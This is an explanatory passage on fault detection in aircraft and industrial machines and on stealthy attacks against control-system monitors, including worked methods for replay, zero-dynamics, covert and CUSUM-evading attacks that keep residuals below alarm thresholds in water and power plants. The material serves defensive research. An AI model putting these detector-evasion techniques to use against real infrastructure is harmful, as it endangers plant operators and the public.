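Goupil and colleagues say that the A350's detector finds smaller oscillations and finds them earlier, but is tricky to tune. Its filter has to follow the normal oscillations that turbulence can cause in the command without adapting to oscillations that a fault can cause in the measured position.

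### Tests on cars, trucks and factory machines

Sheikhi and colleagues' survey describes several newer applications. The table lists four of them.

| Machine | What the engineers modelled | Faults sought | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Steering, with uncertain parameters and delays | Weakened steering actuator, biased command | Estimates both faults within 0.15 seconds |
| Wire bonder for making chips | Linear model with 20 states | Five changes in parameters such as stiffness, three additive vibrations | Implemented on the model |
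| Robot arm for handling chips | Arm with a nonlinear tilt fault | Small tilts | Detects tilts above about 2° |
| Industrial inkjet printer | One nozzle, as a linear model with four states | 11 classes, including dried nozzles | Classifier trained on synthetic faults |

The car result comes from a real vehicle, a Renault Grand Scenic that the Dutch research organisation TNO uses for automated driving. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 4.5 metres in 0.15 seconds, which Sheikhi and colleagues note is much shorter than a human driver's typical reaction time. The result is impressive because the filter estimated both a weak actuator and a biased command at once, though the two can have similar effects on steering.

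In the robot arm, some of the tilts of interest are around a milliradian (0.06°), but the smallest tilt the method can detect is about 35 times larger. In the wire bonder, faults can be less than 0.1% of the normal value and develop slowly. The survey suggests active diagnosis for such machines.

In the printer, the same piezoelectric element ejects the ink and senses conditions in the nozzle, and each jet takes 50 microseconds. The engineers lacked reliable physical models of several faults, so they identified a simple model of the nozzle from data and trained a classifier on simulated faults. This approach suits a machine with many nozzles and few sensors, but the classifier's performance depends on how closely the simulated faults match real ones. The survey does not give false-alarm rates for any of these four machines, so their results are hard to compare with the A380's record.

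Heavy trucks are a harder test for a model because their engines run under so many different conditions. *Methods for Automated Design of Fault Detection and Isolation Systems* (Svärd, 2012) describes work with the truck maker Scania on a diesel engine. Detecting and locating faults helps keep exhaust emissions low and makes repairs quicker. Svärd found that even after substantial modelling work, models of such systems typically cannot capture every operating mode, and the size of the error changes over time.

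Svärd's solution was to keep the physical model but learn the distributions of its residuals from fault-free engine data. An algorithm compares the distribution of recent residuals with the learned distributions and raises an alarm if they differ too much. A residual that is often large during acceleration therefore need not cause an alarm every time the driver accelerates. Svärd also automated the choice of residuals, so engineers could redesign the detector quickly when requirements changed or they learned more about the faults.

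The same methods worked on a truck engine and a simulated wind turbine without special adaptation. Svärd describes their performance as good for the engineering effort required, which is a weaker claim than that they outperformed a hand-built detector. The results still suggest that one design method can work for quite different machines, and that engineers can compensate for some of a model's weaknesses with data instead of improving its equations.

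### Detecting the same fault without a physical model

*No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) calls a detector *model-based* if it uses explicit knowledge of the physical process, such as its state equations, and *model-free* if it treats the process as a black box. Many model-free detectors learn normal behaviour from recorded signals, which takes less engineering work and makes the method easier to reuse on different plants.

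Goupil and colleagues compared the two approaches on the A380's fault. They wanted to avoid building a separate model for every type of actuator, so they looked for a simple way to measure whether a control surface follows its command. In a healthy aircraft, the surface's position matches the command, though it may be delayed, shifted or slightly stretched, and a fault can break this similarity.

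For slow oscillations, they combined three measures over a sliding time window:

D = [ln(2 − ρ) + ln a] · d.

The distance d grows with the difference between the command and the position. The correlation ρ compares their shapes after allowing for a delay. The value a, which is at least 1, compares how much the two signals move up and down relative to their overall spread. If the surface follows its command perfectly, ρ and a are both 1, so D is zero.

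Each measure makes up for a weakness in another. During a strong manoeuvre, the surface lags behind and d becomes large, but the command and position curves still have matching shapes, so the bracket stays small. When the surface is almost still, the command and position are mostly noise and their correlation drops. If ρ is zero, the bracket is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, but d is small and keeps D low. During a slow faulty oscillation, the flight computer reacts by moving the command at the same frequency, which raises the correlation again, so the detector has to rely on d and a. At higher frequencies the computer doesn't react, so a simpler distance is enough.

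Goupil and colleagues first chose thresholds that kept false alarms acceptably rare, then looked for the smallest oscillation their method could detect. They compared its performance with that of the existing model-based method across a range of frequencies. The new method did better in early results, although it performed less well at the lowest frequencies, where the command resembles the fault. Testing was still under way, and for confidentiality they published only normalised amplitudes. The tests used several dozen flight hours of data from simulators and real flights, but they could not use the real recordings to see how the flight computer would respond to an added fault.

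This result supports doing without a physical model. So do the older Airbus aircraft, where basic signal processing was enough to meet less demanding requirements. But the new detector still judges the surface's position against the computer's command. It replaces the equation for the actuator with a much looser rule, that the surface should roughly follow the command. The result therefore doesn't show that an outlier detector trained only on the surface's movements would work as well.

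A fair comparison requires testing both detectors on the same faults in the same data at the same false-alarm rate. Erba and Tippenhauer describe common datasets for industrial control systems as containing normal operation for training and anomalies caused by an intruder for testing, so scores on them mainly measure how well a detector finds attacks rather than accidental faults. The Airbus comparison is more relevant to accidental faults, but it covers only one fault in one kind of machine, so it does not show which approach is better in general.

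### Two frozen sensors on Flight 888T

Consistency checks can fail in service too. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan during a check flight at the end of its lease, killing all seven people on board. The consistency check that failed compared duplicate sensors and did not use a residual from a plant model.

The sensors measure the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The A320 has three of these sensors, and its computers use them to keep the pilots from slowing the aircraft into a stall. FlightGlobal, reporting on the French investigation, says that a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without protecting the sensors. Water got into at least two of them and froze during the flight. According to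 *XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008), an account on an accident website, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and did not move again.

The crew did not know that two sensors were blocked, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigators' final report. They slowed the aircraft at a relatively low altitude to check its behaviour near a stall. Because of the blockage, the protection did not work, and they lost control. The sensors were only one cause of the accident. The investigators also pointed to the crew's lack of training and experience in such flights. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper from the French investigation agency BEA, adds that the crew were demonstrating the protection instead of checking whether it worked.

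Farges explains that a vote among three identical components can isolate only one fault. The vote uses the difference between each pair of readings. If sensors 1 and 2 are stuck at the same angle, their difference is zero, and both differ from sensor 3 as soon as the true angle changes. A fault in sensor 3 would produce the same pattern, so the vote rejects the only working sensor. The two sensors on Flight 888T both stopped in steady flight, when they should have been measuring almost the same angle, so they probably froze at similar values. A majority vote would then have accepted the two frozen sensors, which would explain why the protection failed.

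Duplicate sensors protect against independent faults, but the rinsing exposed several sensors to the same cause of failure at once. The miscalibrated tank gauges had the same problem, and a third gauge calibrated against the same mark would only have made the wrong reading look more certain.

A model could in principle have provided the missing evidence. In steady level flight, the wing has to support the aircraft's weight, and its lift is roughly proportional to the angle of attack, measured from the angle that gives no lift, multiplied by the square of the speed. If the aircraft slows by 30% at the same altitude and flap setting, this angle has to roughly double. Only the third sensor would show the increase, because the other two were frozen. A residual comparing each measured angle with the angle expected from speed and weight could therefore have identified the two frozen sensors as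 wrong.

This residual would not have revealed the problem while the aircraft was cruising steadily, because the frozen readings were still close to the true angle. It would have grown only as the aircraft slowed, much as the fault in the frozen tank gauge shows up when the inflow changes. The model would also have to account for the flaps and for manoeuvres that change the lift. A useful and timely warning to the crew would have depended on the threshold, but unlike the vote, the model would have used evidence from outside the set of identical sensors.

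### Why simple limits and duplicate hardware remain common

Despite such failures, duplicate hardware remains the standard way to detect faults in flight controls. Goupil and colleagues write that all aircraft manufacturers use high levels of hardware redundancy, together with cross-checks and built-in tests. This makes the system easier to design and analyse, and fits well with the certification process. This is partly because, as Hu and Seiler describe, it is difficult to calculate the reliability of a system that depends on a detection algorithm.

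Limit checks are even simpler. Farges describes an air temperature probe on the Dassault Mercure airliner that measures from −99 °C to +50 °C. Some electrical faults push the reading outside this range, so a simple circuit can detect them. If these are the only faults that matter, a model of air temperature would add little. But the circuit would miss a reading that is wrong by 10 °C and still within the range.

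Analytical redundancy adds no hardware cost, because the model can run on the computer that already controls the aircraft. Farges lists this absence of extra cost as an advantage, but it leaves out the engineers' time. Goupil and colleagues describe a strong modelling effort to make a model accurate enough to detect faults and simple enough to run in real time. Airbus had an advantage because it already had actuator models for other purposes, such as building simulators. A company that had to develop a model only for fault detection would pay more.

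A model also needs upkeep, because different actuators require different models and an actuator's behaviour can drift as it ages. Adding measurements may improve a prediction, but it makes the detector depend on more sensors. Airbus could have calculated the A380 actuator's parameters from other measurements, such as the aircraft's speed and flap setting, but losing one of them could have disabled the whole method. Airbus kept the parameters fixed partly because of this risk, even though doing so made the residual larger.

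On the A380, a false alarm switches a control surface to its standby actuator, which leaves that surface without a backup if a real failure follows. Because the real fault is so rare, even a low false-alarm rate could mean that most alarms are false. If a fault occurred once in ten million flight hours and a false alarm once in a million, ten out of eleven alarms would be false, even if the system detected every fault.

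These drawbacks suggest that model-based detection is most attractive when missing a small, well-defined fault has serious consequences and simpler checks cannot find it. Both conditions held on the A380, where earlier detection could save structural weight and the older methods no longer met the requirements. The model was also small, the command came from a computer that had its own monitoring, and the engineers knew what kind of signal to look for. The method's success there is therefore much weaker evidence that a model can detect unforeseen faults across a whole aircraft.

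## Which attacks leave no trace in the residual?

Airbus could describe in advance what a failed component does to a control surface, because component failures don't depend on the detector. A saboteur, however, can study the detector first and choose a manipulation that doesn't show up in the residual. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) describes how control engineers, who used to design against haphazard failures, now also design against opponents who look for weaknesses in their systems.

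A false reading or command enters the model as an added signal, just as a fault does, so the equations stay the same. Some combinations of errors cancel in every residual. Accidental faults seldom produce these combinations unless the faults share a cause, as the frozen sensors on Flight 888T did, but an attacker can aim for them.

A *stealthy attack* is a deliberate manipulation designed so that the residuals raise no alarms, or no more than usual. Some disturb the residual but keep it below the threshold. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) simulates a chemical reactor in which a slowly growing sensor error causes an overflow before a chi-squared test raises any alarm. The attacks below are more troubling in principle because, with an accurate enough model, they do not disturb the residual at all.

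### Three meters that agree

Suppose three meters measure the same quantity and all read 10. The least-squares estimate, the value with the smallest sum of squared differences from the readings, is their average in this case. The residuals are the readings minus the estimate. The table shows what happens when someone adds 2 to one, two or all three readings.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
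| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 12, 10, 10 | 10.67 | 1.33, −0.67, −0.67 |
| 12, 12, 10 | 11.33 | 0.67, 0.67, −1.33 |
| 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 0, 0, 0 |

If an attacker changes one of the three readings, the residuals are visible and the largest belongs to the meter with the false reading. If the attacker changes two, the largest residual belongs to the only correct meter. Early methods for power grids discarded the meter with the largest residual, which in this case would leave two false readings that agree perfectly. If the attacker changes all three, the estimate is wrong by 2 but the residuals are zero, so no threshold, however low, would detect the attack.

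The three errors are the coordinates of a point in space, and the errors that leave no trace in the residual lie on the line where all three are equal. If accidental errors pointed in random directions, only about four in a thousand would fall within 5 degrees of that line. An attacker who controls all three meters can always choose errors that lie exactly on it.

Power grids use a larger version of this calculation. The control centre estimates the state of the grid, mainly the voltage angles at its nodes, from more meters than there are unknowns. In a linear approximation the readings are

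z = Hx + e,

where x is the state, e is the meter error, and the matrix H depends on the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. An alarm sounds if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analyse what happens when an attacker adds a vector a to the readings, an attack they first presented in 2009. If a = Hc for some vector c, the estimate shifts by exactly c, and the new residual is

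(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The attack leaves the residual unchanged, so an alarm that was silent before stays silent. In the example with three meters, H is a column of three ones and c is 2. This is a *false data injection attack* on a static estimator, which uses readings from a single moment.

The attacker rarely needs every meter in the grid, because each voltage angle affects only a few of them. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually put a chosen error into one chosen state variable by changing 10 meters. They also prove that in a grid with m meters and n state variables, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an invisible attack. With three meters and one state variable, this guarantee applies only if the attacker controls all three meters.

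Power engineers already had methods for detecting several bad readings that mask one another. But according to Liu and colleagues, these methods all test the size of the residual, so an attack of this form passes them too.

### What the plant's dynamics add

If the covered tank has three gauges and an attacker adds 2 cm to all of their readings, the readings still match each other, but the tank equation no longer holds. The residual is 2 cm in the first minute and 0.2 cm after that, as with the earlier gauge bias.

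*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) distinguishes static monitors, which only compare measurements from the same moment, from dynamic monitors, which also use the equations that link one moment to the next. A static monitor cannot detect any manipulation of the plant, just as a vote among three working gauges could not reveal the crack in the tank. A dynamic monitor can detect somebody draining the tank, and may need fewer sensors.

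A model-based detector makes the attacker's task harder, because the false readings must fit the plant's equations at every step and also fit the recorded commands.

### Replaying normal readings

In a *replay attack*, the attacker gets readings that fit the model by recording the plant's sensors during normal operation. The attacker later feeds these readings to the control room in place of the current ones while doing something harmful to the plant.

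A replayed gauge is harder to catch than the tank's frozen gauge, because the recording contains the normal noise that a frozen gauge lacks. Neither responds to new commands, so shutting the inlet would expose both. Replay is therefore safest for the attacker while the plant runs steadily.

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, staged such an attack on a laboratory plant with two pumps, two upper water tanks and two lower ones. A Kalman filter generated the residual. The attacker started replaying old readings from one sensor at about 90 seconds and began draining an upper tank ten seconds later. The tank was empty by about 180 seconds. The replay continued until the water had returned to its usual level, at about 280 seconds, because real readings during the recovery would have revealed the attack. The residual stayed below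 the threshold throughout.

The other sensor in this experiment kept reporting real values, so the attacker had to know enough about the pipes to choose a tank whose loss would affect only the replayed sensor. An attacker who controls every sensor needs no model to produce the false readings, but may still need some knowledge of the plant to do useful damage.

The best-known historical case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 and widely believed to have targeted uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran. Teixeira and colleagues, citing a February 2011 technical dossier by Falliere, Murchu and Chien, write that Stuxnet could record and manipulate data in the plant's supervisory network. They count replaying recorded data during a physical attack among its modes of operation. They infer from its complexity that its developers knew a fair amount about both the physical process and the computers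 controlling it. In 2012 they wrote that it had "supposedly" infected a control system and disrupted it.

This is good evidence that real attackers will fake normal readings. But none of these statements establishes that a model-based detector was running, so they don't show that a residual failed to detect the fake readings. A recording of normal operation passes simple limits on the readings whether or not it fits the commands.

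### Pushing where the sensors do not respond

A *zero-dynamics attack* changes the actuator commands in a pattern whose effects cancel before they reach the sensors. The plant's internal state can then move a long way while the readings barely change.

For example, in a simplified version of the four-tank plant, each tank loses a tenth of its water every minute, and each upper tank drains into the lower tank beneath it. Each pump sends a quarter of its flow straight to one lower tank and the rest to the upper tank above the other lower tank. Only the lower tanks have gauges. The attacker speeds up one pump by 0.4 cm a minute and slows the other by the same amount, then makes both changes 20% larger every minute.

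One upper tank now fills and the other empties. In each lower tank, the change in the flow from the pump offsets the change in the flow from above. After 17 minutes, the upper tanks are more than 20 cm from their normal levels, in opposite directions. The lower gauge readings have never moved by more than 0.4 cm, which is less than the 0.5 cm of gauge noise in the earlier examples. If the attack started at a tenth of the size, that movement would also be a tenth as large, and the attacker would need only about 13 more minutes.

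In general, the attack signal has the form

a(k) = gνᵏ,

where g sets the mix of actuators and ν is the factor by which the attack grows each step. Only certain values of ν work. For an attack on all the actuators, they are the values for which some nonzero state x₀ and mix g satisfy

(νI − A)x₀ = Bg,  Cx₀ = 0.

The first equation means that the state grows or shrinks with the attack, and the second means that the sensors do not respond to it. A ν that satisfies both equations is called a *zero* of the plant. If its magnitude is below one, the attack fades and does little harm. If its magnitude is above one, the hidden state grows until something overflows or breaks.

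The plant's design determines which case applies. In the simplified example, ν is 1.2. If more than half of each pump's flow went straight to a lower tank, every zero would have a magnitude below one, so attacks of this kind would decay.

The attack cannot avoid leaving a small trace at first, because the plant is not in the state x₀ when the attack begins. This mismatch moves the lower gauges slightly, as though somebody had shifted 1 cm of water between the upper tanks in the first minute and then left the plant alone.

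Teixeira and colleagues also tried this on the real tanks, with the pipes set so that the plant had an unstable zero. The attack began at about 30 seconds and emptied an upper tank at about 55 seconds, with only a slight rise in the residual. Soon after the tank emptied, one pump reached its limit and could no longer follow the pattern, so the residual rose sharply and crossed the detector's threshold.

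### Subtracting the evidence

In a *covert attack*, the attacker does not need to find such a pattern. *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) considers an attacker who can read and alter both the commands and the measurements. The attacker changes the commands at will, uses a model of the plant to calculate the effect on the measurements, and subtracts that effect before the measurements reach the controller.

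Suppose the attacker secretly reduces the tank's inflow by 3 cm a minute. After one, two and three minutes, the level is 3, 5.7 and 8.1 cm below normal, and the attacker adds the same amounts to the gauge readings. The level eventually settles at 70 cm, below the alarm limit of 80 cm, while the gauge still reads 100 cm. If the operator then opens the valve further to add 10 cm a minute, the reading is 10, 19 and 27.1 cm higher after one, two and three minutes, as it should be, so changing the command does not expose this attack as it would a replay.

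Smith shows that if the attacker's model is exact, the controller receives the same measurements as it would from an untouched plant, including the effects of noise and disturbances. Neither knowing the noise perfectly nor injecting test signals would reveal the attacker. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) classifies covert attacks as "perfectly undetectable" because their impact never shows in the sensor readings.

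Smith simulated the attack on two irrigation canals, 2 km and 4 km long, with sluice gates controlled over a network. The covert controller held the water in the first canal 0.1 m below the operators' target. When they raised the target from 0.64 m to 0.94 m, the real level rose to 0.84 m while the reported level reached 0.94 m. The largest trace was a ten-minute deviation of 0.03 m in the reported level of the second canal, just after the attack began. Smith expected noise and small changes in flow to hide this deviation, though the simulation had no sensor noise.

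### Why a better test does not help

These attacks have a common structure, which Pasqualetti and colleagues state as a condition for linear plants. Write y(x, a, t) for the measurements at time t when the plant starts in state x under attack a. The attack is undetectable if and only if there are two initial states x₁ and x₂ for which

y(x₁, a, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t.

An attack leaves no trace in the residual if the measurements could also have come from the healthy plant in another initial state. For example, if an attacker makes three meters read 12, their readings match those of three working meters when the quantity is 12. Similarly, the covert attack on the tank produces the same readings as a healthy tank at 100 cm.

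A detector's output depends only on the recorded signals. If an attack produces the same record as the healthy plant, any detector that raises an alarm for the attack will also raise false alarms in normal operation. This applies to a chi-squared test, a CUSUM and a neural network trained on years of data. A longer record does not help if the attack still produces the same signals as the healthy plant.

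Noise makes the measurements random, but an attack that satisfies the condition still gives them the distribution they would have if the plant were healthy and in the other state, so any test raises alarms at the same rate in both cases. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that an attack can also escape detection by resembling the noise, even if it would have been visible without noise.

Test signals do not remove the limit either. In a linear plant, a test signal adds the same response to the measurements whether or not there is an attack. An attack that leaves the measurements unchanged without the test signal therefore also leaves them unchanged with it. A test signal can expose a replay attack, because an old recording lacks the response. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude from this that replay is not the worst case a defender can face.

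The result assumes that the initial state is unknown. An engineer who had just measured the water in the tank by hand could rule out the healthy explanation if it required a different level. The result also assumes a linear plant, and the pump that reached its limit in the four-tank experiment shows how a departure from linearity can expose an attack. Most importantly, the condition applies to a particular set of signals and of channels under the attacker's control. Adding a flow meter that the attacker cannot alter changes the record, which may then differ between the attacked plant and a healthy one. Engineers can check the condition from the model before an attack occurs, as they can the rank conditions for faults.

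The same argument rules out any test on the predicted pictures of the diamond vault, so Christiano proposes looking for evidence in the computation that produced them.

### How much does the attacker have to know?

One objection is that nobody outside the plant has a perfect model of it, let alone access to every signal. Teixeira and colleagues help examine this objection by separating what attackers know about the system, which data they can read, and what they can alter. The table compares the four classes on these three points.

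| Attack | Must know | Must read | Must alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data injection | How the meters currently depend on the state | Nothing | A suitable set of meters |
| Replay | Nothing, if it covers every sensor | The sensors it will replay | The same sensors, and the plant |
| Zero-dynamics | An accurate model of the plant | Nothing | Actuator commands |
| Covert | An accurate model of the plant | Commands and measurements | Commands and measurements |

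Sources disagree about how much an attacker must know to carry out the covert attack in the last row. Teixeira and colleagues write that it requires full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the detector. Smith requires only a model of the plant, and the derivation supports this, since the altered measurements match those of a healthy plant whatever the controller does with them.

The objection is strongest for power grids. Liu and colleagues themselves say that maintenance and unexpected outages often change a grid's layout, and that normally only the control centres have the current version. Many meters are in protected places such as substations. The linear model that Liu and colleagues use also becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the damage from an attack, and experienced operators might notice that something is wrong.

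Researchers still assume a well-informed attacker. Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, assume the attacker has full knowledge of the plant, controller and detector. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, call this assumption common and acknowledge that it may not hold in every practical situation, but defend it as a worst-case benchmark. Hashemi and colleagues compare it to designing a building for a 1,000-year earthquake. A system that performs acceptably against the strongest attacker should also do so against weaker ones.

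That is a reason to study the worst case, but it doesn't show that it is likely. Better evidence comes from attacks with imperfect models. The zero-dynamics attack on the four-tank plant used a linear approximation of a nonlinear system, yet it emptied a tank before the alarm went off. Teixeira and colleagues describe a version that needs a model of only one part of the plant and its connections to the rest. They also cite earlier experiments on power-system control software in which attackers with limited knowledge of the model went undetected.

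Smith considers a covert attacker's model accurate enough in practice if its error is smaller than the error the controller was designed to tolerate. This condition seems too weak to keep the attack hidden, because a controller can tolerate an error that a sensitive detector would notice. In Smith's equations, the attack leaves a trace in the measurements equal to the model error applied to the attacker's commands.

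Suppose the attacker believes that the tank keeps 88% of any surplus each minute instead of 90%. Because of this error, they add too little to the readings while secretly reducing the inflow by 3 cm a minute. The gauge drifts down to 95 cm and the residual settles at −0.5 cm. That is as large as the effect of the limescale in the outlet pipe, which a CUSUM needed about 45 minutes to detect. But the true level drops below its alarm limit after 11 minutes. A more patient attacker who reduced the inflow by half as much would also halve the residual.

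Attackers who can read the commands and measurements can, in principle, improve their models by estimating the plant's equations from this data, with the same methods that engineers use. The inputs must vary enough in the recorded data, so this is easiest in a plant whose operating conditions change a lot.

The objection is therefore stronger against some attacks than others. Exact invisibility is probably rare when an outsider has to guess the model of a large, changing system. The objection is much weaker for small plants with well-known physics, for replay attacks, where the false data are the plant's own earlier measurements, and for attacks by insiders. Pasqualetti and colleagues cite the Maroochy Water breach in Australia as an insider attack, and point out that the usual security methods, such as authentication and access control, are ineffective against people who are authorised to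 use the system.

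## How much harm can a hidden attacker do, and what limits it?

Attackers who cannot remove every trace of a manipulation from the residual can still try to keep the residual below the alarm threshold. Even a detector that never catches them can be useful, because a lower threshold reduces the harm they can do without triggering an alarm.

### No alarms, or no more than usual

Hashemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stealthy attack. A *zero-alarm attack* never pushes the test statistic above its threshold. A *hidden attack* keeps the alarm rate the same as in the healthy plant. In both, the attacker can read and change every sensor signal and knows what the detector predicts, and can therefore cancel the residual the real reading would have caused, including noise, and substitute a different one.

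An absence of alarms can look suspicious. If a healthy plant raises false alarms in 5% of samples, the chance of no alarms in 100 samples is only about 0.6%. A hidden attack avoids suspicion by raising alarms at the usual rate. It also gives the attacker more freedom, because the alarm rule does not limit how far a residual may exceed the threshold. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that hidden attacks have no finite worst case.

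In their simulation of a plant with two sensors, however, the range of states the attacker could reach grew noticeably only when the statistic in those 5% of samples was at least ten times the threshold. With Gaussian noise, the healthy plant would produce such a value about once in ten trillion samples. An operator who checked the size of the alarms as well as their number would notice the attack. Hashemi and colleagues call for combined or modified detectors, and a second, much higher threshold would be a simple example.

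### How far a false reading can drift

Suppose there is no noise and an attacker adds a(k) cm to the tank's gauge reading. The parity residual is then

p(k+1) = a(k+1) − 0.9a(k).

If the alarm sounds only when this residual exceeds 0.1 cm, the attacker can choose

a(k+1) = 0.9a(k) + 0.1,

which gives 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on. To stay consistent with the model, the false surplus has to drain like real water. Its growth therefore slows down and stops at 1.0 cm, where the tenth that drains each minute equals the 0.1 cm that the detector permits. If a controller holds the reading at 100 cm, the true level ends up at 99 cm.

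A CUSUM permits less error in the long run, because it subtracts a fixed allowance from the residual at each step and eventually raises an alarm if the residual stays above that allowance. With an allowance of 0.05 cm, the error in the false reading levels off at 0.5 cm. The attacker can start with one larger residual that raises the CUSUM to its threshold, but the extra error fades.

If the coefficient is 1 instead of 0.9, as in a tank without an outlet, nothing drains and the error never levels off.

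| Residual the attacker can sustain | Coefficient 0.9 | Coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm (fixed threshold) | Error levels off at 1.0 cm | Error grows by 0.1 cm a minute |
| 0.05 cm (CUSUM) | Error levels off at 0.5 cm | Error grows by 0.05 cm a minute |

In a plant that is unstable on its own, the error can grow faster and faster. An observer cannot prevent this, because it calculates its corrections from the residual, which the attacker chooses.

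Real thresholds must leave room for noise, which also gives the attacker more room. With gauge noise of 0.5 cm, a fixed threshold of 4.23 standard deviations permits a residual of 2.8 cm. An attacker who can cancel the noise could build up an error of 28 cm. If the controller corrects the reading quickly, the true level would fall below its alarm limit of 80 cm in about 12 minutes. The CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation has an allowance of half a standard deviation, which limits the lasting error to 3.4 cm. By using up the CUSUM's threshold all at once, the attacker could briefly raise the error to about 11 cm.

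Umsonst and Sandberg found a similar difference on their laboratory heaters. With both tests set for the same average time between false alarms, an undetected half-hour attack raised one heater's temperature by 3.6 °C when the detector used a moving average and by about 18 °C when it used only the current residual. In both cases, the attack held the test statistic almost constant at the threshold, which an observant operator would have found odd.

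### A perfect score that meant little

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) first evaluated their detector in the usual way, by attacking a room-sized water treatment testbed and counting how many attacks the detector caught. In one stage, a controller starts an acid pump when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops it when the pH falls below 6.95. If the pH drops below 5, the acid damages filter membranes and pipes.

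One attack faked a high pH reading to keep the pump running, and both a stateless test and a CUSUM detected it. A second attack made the pump ignore the command to stop while reporting that it had stopped, and only the CUSUM detected it. The CUSUM also easily detected several random attacks, so a standard evaluation would have given it a detection rate of 100%.

Urbina and colleagues argue that this result mainly shows how easy it is to create attacks that a detector can catch. These attacks were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold can choose a manipulation that stays below the threshold. If the engineer lowers the threshold, the attacker can switch to a smaller manipulation. The detection rate against this attacker is by definition 0% for every detector, so it can't be used to compare detectors either.

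They propose scoring a detector by the harm an undetected attack can do, at a given average time between false alarms. The engineer first picks a quantity that matters for safety, such as the pH. For each threshold, the evaluation then has two parts:

1. Run the detector on data without attacks and divide the duration by the number of false alarms.
2. Calculate an attack that moves the false reading as far as the test permits at every step, and measure how far it shifts the chosen quantity per unit of time.

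This attack can deviate from the prediction by the full threshold at every step against a stateless test, but against a CUSUM it can use up the threshold only once and is then limited to the allowance at each step. One detector is better than another if it permits less harm for the same time between false alarms. Urbina and colleagues prefer this measure to a false alarm rate, because a rate of 0.1% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the test makes a decision.

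This measure seems much better than a detection rate, but it still depends on finding the worst attack. The attack that does the most harm at each step may not do the most harm over an hour, so the score could make a detector look safer than it is.

### Results from a testbed, a water utility and a simulation

Urbina and colleagues used their measure in three settings. Data from a working plant give the most realistic false alarms, but researchers cannot attack the plant. A simulation allows any attack but gives less realistic false alarms. A testbed allows real attacks, except those that would break the equipment.

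The comparison on the testbed's pH stage covered three models and used ten undetected attacks, which lasted four minutes on average. Against the best model, a nonlinear one of order 100, the attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5. Against a nonlinear model of order 50 or a linear one of order 20, this took less than three minutes. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded against all three. A simpler linear model had been enough for the perfect detection score.

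Another target was a tank that overflows at 1.1 m. The controller closes the inlet when the reading reaches 0.8 m, so an attacker who wants a flood has to make the reading at least 0.3 m too low by then. The level changes only by the inflow minus the outflow, so its coefficient is 1 and the error has no natural limit. However, the attacker has only until the inlet closes to build up the error.

Urbina and colleagues tried 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. The stateless test could prevent an overflow only with thresholds so low that they caused many false alarms. The CUSUM test prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. That average is quite uncertain because their recording without attacks lasted eight hours, which gives only about three false alarms.

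For the field data, they recorded network traffic at a large water facility in the United States with more than 100 controllers. They modelled the 3.2% of signals that varied continuously and calculated how much harm undetected ten-minute attacks could have done. The CUSUM again permitted less harm than the stateless test. Adding a second, closely correlated signal to the model reduced the harm further, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

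The field models were *output-only* models, which predict the next reading from earlier readings without using the commands. A *state-space* model like the tank's also uses the commands. In a simulation of a power grid that has to stay near 60 Hz, state-space models reduced the largest undetected frequency deviation by about a factor of ten. A likely reason is that the threshold for an output-only model has to be high enough to allow for changes that the controller ordered, which lets an attacker make larger changes without being detected.

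In the same simulation, a hidden attacker could do less harm under the CUSUM than under the stateless test with both kinds of model, except at settings that caused a false alarm every few seconds. The advantage of stateful tests such as the CUSUM is the most consistent result across the three settings, and it is useful because Urbina and colleagues found that the vast majority of earlier work used stateless tests.

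However, an attacker does not need to know a CUSUM's threshold. *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures* (Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou, 2019) points out that the attacks above require an exact estimate of the CUSUM's current value, which unpredictable noise can spoil. Its attacker instead sends the detector's predicted reading plus or minus the allowance, which keeps the CUSUM at zero whatever its threshold. The attacker gives up only the head start, which matters little in a long attack. In a subtler version, the attacker reports a scaled-down copy of the plant's real residuals so that the false ones still look like noise. The attack made a tank overflow in a real water treatment testbed.

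Ghaeini and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled examples of normal operation and attacks, and they report that it detected such attacks with precision and sensitivity above 99%. Urbina and colleagues' objection seems to apply here too, since a high score against a fixed attack does not show how much harm an attacker could do after adapting to the classifier.

### Sensors, actuators and the choice of controller

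False readings are easier to hide than false commands because the attacker chooses the exact number the detector receives. Someone who manipulates an actuator has to predict how the plant will respond. In a power grid, for example, a sudden rise in demand may push the residual over the threshold. Urbina and colleagues gave their simulated attacker perfect knowledge of future demand, so real attacks on actuators would probably have to be more cautious and do less harm.

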